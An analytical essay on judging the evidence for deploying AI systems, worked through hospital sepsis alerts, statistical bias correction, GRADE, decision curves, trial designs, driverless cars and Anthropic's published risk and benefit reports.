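Weak studies are usually used to support premise 1. A before-after study finds 17% fewer deaths, and whoever makes the comparison counts the whole reduction as an effect of the software. If half of the reduction came from a mild winter, premise 3 may be false even though the weighing was done correctly.

Weak studies also affect premise 2, where their effect is harder to notice. A study of a few hundred patients will rarely detect a rise in gut infections, so its report mentions no harm, and the hospital counts the harm as zero. Premise 4 needs evidence that most studies don't collect, such as how patients would have done with the staff training alone.

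Premise 5 is a value judgement, and it doesn't account for who benefits and who is harmed. Patients with sepsis may benefit from an alert while patients without sepsis get antibiotics they don't need, and the vendor is paid in both cases.

### Two ways to tilt the decision

Suppose a hospital group expects 300 deaths among its sepsis patients next year. A before-after study of an alert system reports a relative risk of death of 0.83, which would mean 51 fewer deaths. Some nurses worry that answering false alerts will take them away from patients who don't have sepsis. They guess this could cause 10 deaths a year, but nobody has measured the effect.

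Two committees can read the same evidence and reach opposite decisions because they disagree about which side has to prove its case. One accepts the 51 because it comes from a published study, counts the 10 as zero because nobody has proved the harm, and deploys the system. The other counts the 51 as zero because the study wasn't randomised, counts the 10 in full because the harm is possible, and rejects the system.

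The first committee's rule favours almost any product with a favourable study, because vendors have a reason to pay for studies of benefit and nobody has the same reason to pay for studies of harm. The rule is most dangerous for rare disasters, because the harm may not be proven until the disaster happens. The second committee's rule would have kept out many useful things that hospitals adopted before anyone ran a trial. It also treats the status quo as harmless, although 300 people are expected to die if nothing changes.

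A fairer rule is to use the best estimates of both benefit and harm, with realistic margins of error, and to discount each for weaknesses in its evidence. The committee might still choose to be cautious, for example because the harm would fall on people who can't refuse it, but it would be making that choice openly rather than building it into the standard of proof.

### Discounting a result for its design

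We can calculate a discount. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the relative risk, because effects that multiply on the ordinary scale add on the log scale. In the invented study, the relative risk is 0.83, and its log is −0.186. Suppose the standard error of that log, which measures how much the estimate varies by chance, is 0.08.

The analyst then has to estimate how wrong the design itself is likely to be. Say that before-after studies of this kind make alerts look better by 0.10 on the log scale, on average, and that this bias varies from study to study with a standard deviation of 0.10. The correction is

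corrected log relative risk = reported log relative risk − average bias = −0.186 + 0.10 = −0.086

corrected standard error = √(0.08² + 0.10²) = 0.128.

Converted back, the relative risk is 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 1.18. With 300 expected deaths, the best estimate is about 25 fewer deaths, with an interval from 86 fewer to 54 more. The alerts have about a three-in-four chance of reducing deaths at all.

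Before the correction, the interval ran from 87 fewer deaths to 9 fewer. The correction hardly changed the optimistic end, because the study could still be right, but it moved the pessimistic end from a small benefit to a serious harm.

A study of the same design with ten times as many patients would still give a corrected interval of 0.75 to 1.12, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about bias, which a larger sample doesn't reduce.

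The bias figures are assumptions, and the answer depends on them:

| Assumed bias (standard deviation) | Corrected relative risk (95% interval) | Deaths averted, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0.83 (0.71–0.97) | 51 |
| 0 on average (0.10) | 0.83 (0.65–1.07) | 51 |
| −0.05 (0.10) | 0.87 (0.68–1.12) | 38 |
| −0.10 (0.10) | 0.92 (0.71–1.18) | 25 |
| −0.20 (0.10) | 1.01 (0.79–1.30) | −4 |
| +0.10 (0.10) | 0.75 (0.58–0.97) | 75 |

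The last row covers a study whose design hid some of the benefit, for instance because a pandemic began soon after the launch. In the second row, the analyst thinks bias is equally likely in either direction, but the interval still widens enough to include no effect.

### Where a bias figure can come from

Two real programmes give a rough idea of the size of this bias. At Kaiser Permanente, adjustment moved the relative risk from about 0.77 to 0.84, a difference of −0.08 on the log scale. For CHARTWatch, accounting for the comparison units moved it from 0.74 to 0.79, a difference of −0.07. An assumed bias of −0.10 is therefore not excessive, particularly as neither adjustment is likely to have removed all of the bias. However, two programmes are weak evidence for a general rule.

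Comparing pooled results is another way to estimate the bias. The mostly non-randomised studies of sepsis alerts gave a relative risk of 0.81, and the seven randomised trials gave 0.84, so the average bias would be only −0.04. But the trials were so small that the margin of error on this figure runs from about −0.40 to +0.32. Past studies of sepsis alerts are therefore not enough to determine how much to discount the next one.

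Rebecca Turner, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues described a more careful procedure in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009). Assessors first describe the ideal study that would answer the question. They then list the ways the real study falls short of it, such as differences between the groups or missing outcomes, and each assessor gives a range for how far each flaw could have shifted the result. The analyst adds up the shifts and their uncertainties and corrects the estimate as above.

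The bias ranges are guesses, and a hospital eager to buy the system will guess low. But leaving the study uncorrected means assuming that the bias is exactly zero, which is the least believable figure in the table. Writing the guess down at least lets others challenge it. A committee can guard against wishful thinking by agreeing on the bias figures before it sees the study's result.

### Grading the evidence in words

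Most guideline panels use GRADE instead of such numbers. It rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Panels lower the grade for risk of bias, inconsistent results, wide margins of error, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, and evidence about patients or outcomes other than the ones in question. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if more treatment produces a larger effect, or if the likely biases would have made the benefit look smaller.

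The invented before-after study would start at low and probably drop to very low, the grade that the sepsis guideline panel gave the evidence on antibiotic timing. Waymo's injury figures also come from an observational comparison, but their grade could rise because the relative risk is 0.18, and GRADE's usual benchmark for a very large effect is a relative risk below 0.2. Without the adjustment for crashes not reported to the police, Waymo's relative risk is about 0.26, which still counts as a large effect. A relative risk of 0.83 is far from either benchmark.

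GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A panel can recommend something on weak evidence if the possible benefit is large and the harm small, as long as it says the evidence is weak. This is useful in deployment decisions, where the evidence is often inconclusive and the committee still has to act. But a committee can't tell from a rating of "very low certainty" whether to expect 25 fewer deaths or none, so it also needs a numerical estimate of the benefit if it has to weigh that benefit against a harm.

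### Net benefit, and what it takes for granted

Researchers who test prediction models have their own way of setting benefits against harms, called decision-curve analysis. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006. It starts by asking how many patients a clinician would be willing to check in order to find one true case. If the answer is 10, the clinician is willing to act on a 10% risk, and implicitly treats one missed case as being as bad as nine unnecessary checks. The formula is

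net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the risk at which the clinician would act.

At the Tufts hospitals, Epic's second sepsis model flagged about 20 patients with sepsis and 120 without it in every 1,000. For a clinician willing to check up to 10 patients to find one case (*p* = 0.1), the net benefit is 0.020 − 0.120 ÷ 9, or about 0.007. This is equivalent to finding seven septic patients per 1,000 with no false alerts. For a busier clinician willing to check only five (*p* = 0.2), the net benefit is 0.020 − 0.120 ÷ 4, or −0.010, so they would be better off without the alerts. The net benefit is zero for a clinician willing to check seven. A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of values of *p* and compares the model with flagging everyone and flagging no one.

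This is much more useful than an AUROC, because it shows that the same model can be worth having on one ward and not on another. But the formula counts every true positive as a full benefit, even when the patient's doctor had already ordered antibiotics. If half of the 20 true alerts came too late to matter, the net benefit for the more patient clinician would fall from 0.007 to −0.003. The name "net benefit" could therefore mislead readers into thinking that patients did better. It measures how useful the predictions would be if acting on them worked as well as the clinician assumes, and premise 1 has to establish that it does.

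### Trials first

The most demanding position is that hospitals should not use AI systems widely until randomised trials have shown a benefit. Taj and colleagues, who reviewed live studies of AI in internal medicine, call for trials at several centres, large enough to detect a change in deaths or organ failure. They want researchers to state in advance how the system is supposed to help and measure that directly, report harms as rigorously as benefits, and work out the costs. They also want trials in health systems with different levels of resources, since a tool that works in a rich hospital may fail in a poor one.

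Even so, they recommend "cautious, monitored adoption" until the trials exist, rather than asking hospitals to switch everything off. The sepsis guideline panel was stricter and declined to recommend newer rapid tests.

Requiring trials makes most sense when a mistake would be fatal and the people at risk have no say. A patient on a ward can't opt out of the hospital's deterioration score, and usually doesn't know it exists. The trial of kidney alerts at Yale's affiliated hospitals shows why trials matter. The alert was accurate and seemed harmless, but it was associated with more deaths at the two smaller hospitals.

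The position is weakest on speed and cost. Detecting a modest fall in deaths can take hundreds of thousands of patients, as the figures behind SCREEN showed. Epic replaced its first sepsis model after four years, and companies now replace language models within months. By the time a conventional trial has results, the hospital may be running different software. If every product needs a trial before it can be used, only large companies with slow-changing products will be able to comply.

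### Randomising as the system rolls out

*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) sets out a middle position. The report came from the medical journal *JAMA*'s summit on AI. Its authors include Karandeep Singh, who helped expose the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model, and Suchi Saria, senior author of the TREWS study.

They want evidence that AI tools improve health, and complain that most standards for responsible use cover only safety or whether a hospital followed the right procedures. But they consider it "quite impractical" to rely on current randomised trials. A tool's effect depends on its interface, user training and setting, so one tool might need several trials. Trials can also be very large. One study of whether a smartwatch could detect an irregular heartbeat had to enrol more than 400,000 people. If an evaluation costs more than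 developing the tool did, as it can, researchers may skip it or run it only at a well-equipped teaching hospital, whose results may not apply elsewhere.

They propose instead to make trials cheaper by building them into ordinary care. The record software can assign patients or wards at random and collect the outcomes. A platform trial can compare several tools under one set of rules, adding and dropping tools as it goes. Insurers and other companies already run quick randomised comparisons of their software, known as A/B tests, but hospitals rarely do. Angus and colleagues suggest that hospitals may dislike the idea of experimenting, or believe random assignment is unnecessary or too difficult.

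A hypothetical calculation shows what a hospital group could gain. The corrected estimate is that the alerts avert 25 deaths a year. To simplify the uncertainty, the calculation assumes a 75% chance that they avert 45 deaths a year and a 25% chance that they cause 35 a year, which still averages to 25 averted.

- If the group switches the alerts on everywhere and leaves them on, it can expect to avert 125 deaths over five years.
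- If it switches them on in a random half of its hospitals for a year, and then does whatever the result supports, it averts about 12 deaths in the first year. If the trial always gives the right answer, it averts about 34 in each later year, because it no longer runs the risk of using harmful alerts. The five-year total is about 148.

A real trial of this size would sometimes give the wrong answer, because only about 280 people would die in it. Allowing for that, the five-year total is about 130, barely better than 125. Several hospital groups that pooled their data would do better, because they would get a clearer answer in the same year.

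The advantage also depends on how long the trial's result stays useful. If the vendor replaced the software every two years and each new version had to be tested from scratch, the group would prevent more deaths by switching the alerts on everywhere. Frequent updates therefore favour a permanent randomised holdout over one-off trials.

The bigger obstacle is that few hospitals can do any of this. Angus and colleagues quote Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, who doesn't believe any US health system can validate an AI algorithm used in patient care. Their report proposes shared national data, help for hospitals that take part in evaluations, and public money, but it leaves open who would be responsible for evaluating a given tool. Unless someone has that responsibility, a small hospital will probably keep using whatever tool comes with its record software.

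### Less evidence for cheap and reversible tools

The third position is that weaker evidence is enough for a tool that costs little, is easy to switch off and can't do much harm. On this view, a spelling checker doesn't need a randomised trial. The FDA applies a version of this principle. According to Angus and colleagues, it adjusts its demands to a device's risk and function, and aims for the "least burdensome" assurance that the device is safe and effective.

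The principle is sound but easy to misapply. Epic's sepsis model looked cheap because hospitals already had the software and only had to turn it on, but it took up nurses' time, which didn't appear on any invoice. A tool can also look administrative and still affect patients. Angus and colleagues give the example of operating-room scheduling software, which might save the hospital money and also change how long patients wait for urgent surgery. People might not connect the two, because no rule requires anyone to evaluate such software.

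Deployments also tend to become harder to reverse with use. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, notes that some AI tools are now so embedded in hospital work that staff cannot opt out. Once nurses rely on alerts instead of their own checks, switching the software off could be more dangerous than never having installed it.

The amount of evidence should depend on the harm an error would cause, multiplied by the number of people the tool affects, and not on the tool's price. Software that drafts a referral letter for a doctor to read and sign needs only a short local test. A deterioration score needs more evidence. If the hospital uses low scores to cancel overnight checks, the same software needs still more, because a patient it misses then gets less care than before.

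### When waiting costs lives

The last position is that asking for more evidence can also do harm, because if a system saves lives, some patients it would have saved die while the hospital waits for a trial. MetroHealth's team reasoned this way when it stopped withholding its sepsis alerts. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made the best-known version of this argument, about driverless cars, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In their simulations, allowing the cars on the road when they were slightly safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

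Delaying an alert system that works does lose lives, and people who demand trials should have to respond to that argument with numbers. But the number of lives lost depends on the size of the benefit, which is in dispute. In the invented hospital group, a two-year wait would lead to 102 more deaths if the before-after study is right and 50 more if the discounted estimate is right. There is also a one-in-four chance that the alerts do harm, in which case waiting would save lives. Anyone who uses the undiscounted 102 to argue against a trial is assuming the benefit that the trial is supposed to measure.

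Waymo's case is much stronger. On the kinds of streets where its cars already drive, a long pause to collect more evidence of the same kind would probably lead to avoidable injuries. The cars also pose a risk to pedestrians and other drivers who never chose to take part, although they would benefit too if the cars are safer.

A hospital group that has to install the software in stages anyway can draw the order by lottery. The delay argument also tends to leave out this option and include only deploying everywhere or waiting.

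### How one frontier AI developer counts benefits

Developers of the most capable AI models face the same decision, with far larger potential benefits and harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, states the aim that its models' benefits should outweigh their downsides for the world at large. It requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify the risks.

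The policy contains a version of the delay argument. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. An earlier essay, quoted in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledges that nearly every way of reducing AI risk has this problem, apart from "race forward and hope that the benefits outweigh the costs".

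Such reasoning compares the risk from one company's models with the risk that other companies' models would pose anyway. That comparison is legitimate, but it has to be applied to the benefits as well. If a rival would have released a similar model a month later, most of the first model's benefits would have happened anyway. A company that weighs only its additional risk against its total benefit will nearly always find that deployment is justified.

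In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic avoids this mistake in principle, since it looks at benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole. Its evidence is a list of activities, including discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, scientific software that more than 10,000 scientists used in 28 days, published safety methods, and advice to policymakers. Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

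None of these items measures how much better off anyone is. A count of scientists who used a tool, like a count of nurses who opened an alert, measures only use. The value of advising a government depends on what the government would have done without the advice. Anthropic does not claim that the list measures benefit. It calls the list a brief outline, says its argument may have to rely more on this part if risks rise, and admits that speeding up AI development in general could be good or bad on balance.

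The evidence on risk is more detailed than the evidence on benefit, though not always strong. The policy requires tests of what each model can do, an analysis of each kind of catastrophe and a description of the safeguards. But METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). That review covered one kind of risk and did not cover the claims of benefit. The policy's list of what outside reviewers should address includes whether a report gives enough information to assess the risks, but it has no equivalent item for the benefits.

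By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It still concluded that its work passed the cost-benefit test. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises the benefits the company listed this time, including the restricted release of its Mythos Preview model, support for some safety laws, and openness about its own failures. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of them but thinks Anthropic "cannot be objective about this".

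That is a fair objection to any company that grades its own benefits, but a more basic problem is that the risks and benefits are not measured in a common unit. By Mowshowitz's account, the August report gives rough probabilities for each step towards a catastrophe with a new biological weapon, and cites overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The list of benefits has no comparable figures, so a reader who disagrees with one of the probabilities can recalculate the risk but not whether the benefits outweigh it.

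Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more concrete examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, dashboards that Claude built from clinic registers showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. People defending software used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws. In addition, 81,000 users described what they wanted from AI.

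These examples are plausible, and some may have saved lives. In the terms used for hospital alerts, though, the faster Ebola report is a before-after comparison of a process measure. The survey shows what users hope for. The security figure counts detections, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Since attackers can use the same skills to find flaws, a proper estimate would also have to compare how many flaws defenders fixed and how many attackers exploited, with and without the model.

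Better evidence is possible, at least for some uses. The trials in Nairobi randomised clinical officers and then followed their patients. A developer that releases a model in stages could choose at random which of the willing organisations get it first, and compare their results over the next few months with those of the organisations still waiting. That would not measure effects on the whole economy or on the pace of the AI race, and no trial can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Those parts of the decision have to rest mostly on judgement. Discounting the claimed benefits matters more there, because a large benefit that nobody has measured can otherwise justify almost any risk.

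### Matching the study to the claim

| Claim | Least demanding design that can support it | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts well here | Silent test on local patients, counting only scores from before staff suspected anything | "The AUROC is high, so it will warn us in time" |
| Staff respond to the alerts | Comparison with similar patients whose alerts stay hidden | "Treatment followed the alert, so the alert caused it" |
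| Patients get faster care | Staggered rollout with a comparison group at the same time | "Antibiotics came sooner, so fewer patients died" |
| Fewer patients die | Randomised trial, or a large staggered rollout, that counts all deaths | "Deaths fell after the launch, so the system saved lives" |
| The system does no serious harm | Trial large enough to detect the harm in question | "Nobody reported any harm, so there was none" |
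| AI makes a company more productive | Comparison with similar teams, measured in finished products | "We write twice as much code, so we produce twice as much" |
| Driverless cars are safer | Crash rates matched by place and type of road | "They crash less per mile than the national average, so they are safer" |
| The benefits outweigh the risks | Estimates of both, discounted for design and compared with the same alternative | "The benefit is proven and the risk is speculative" |
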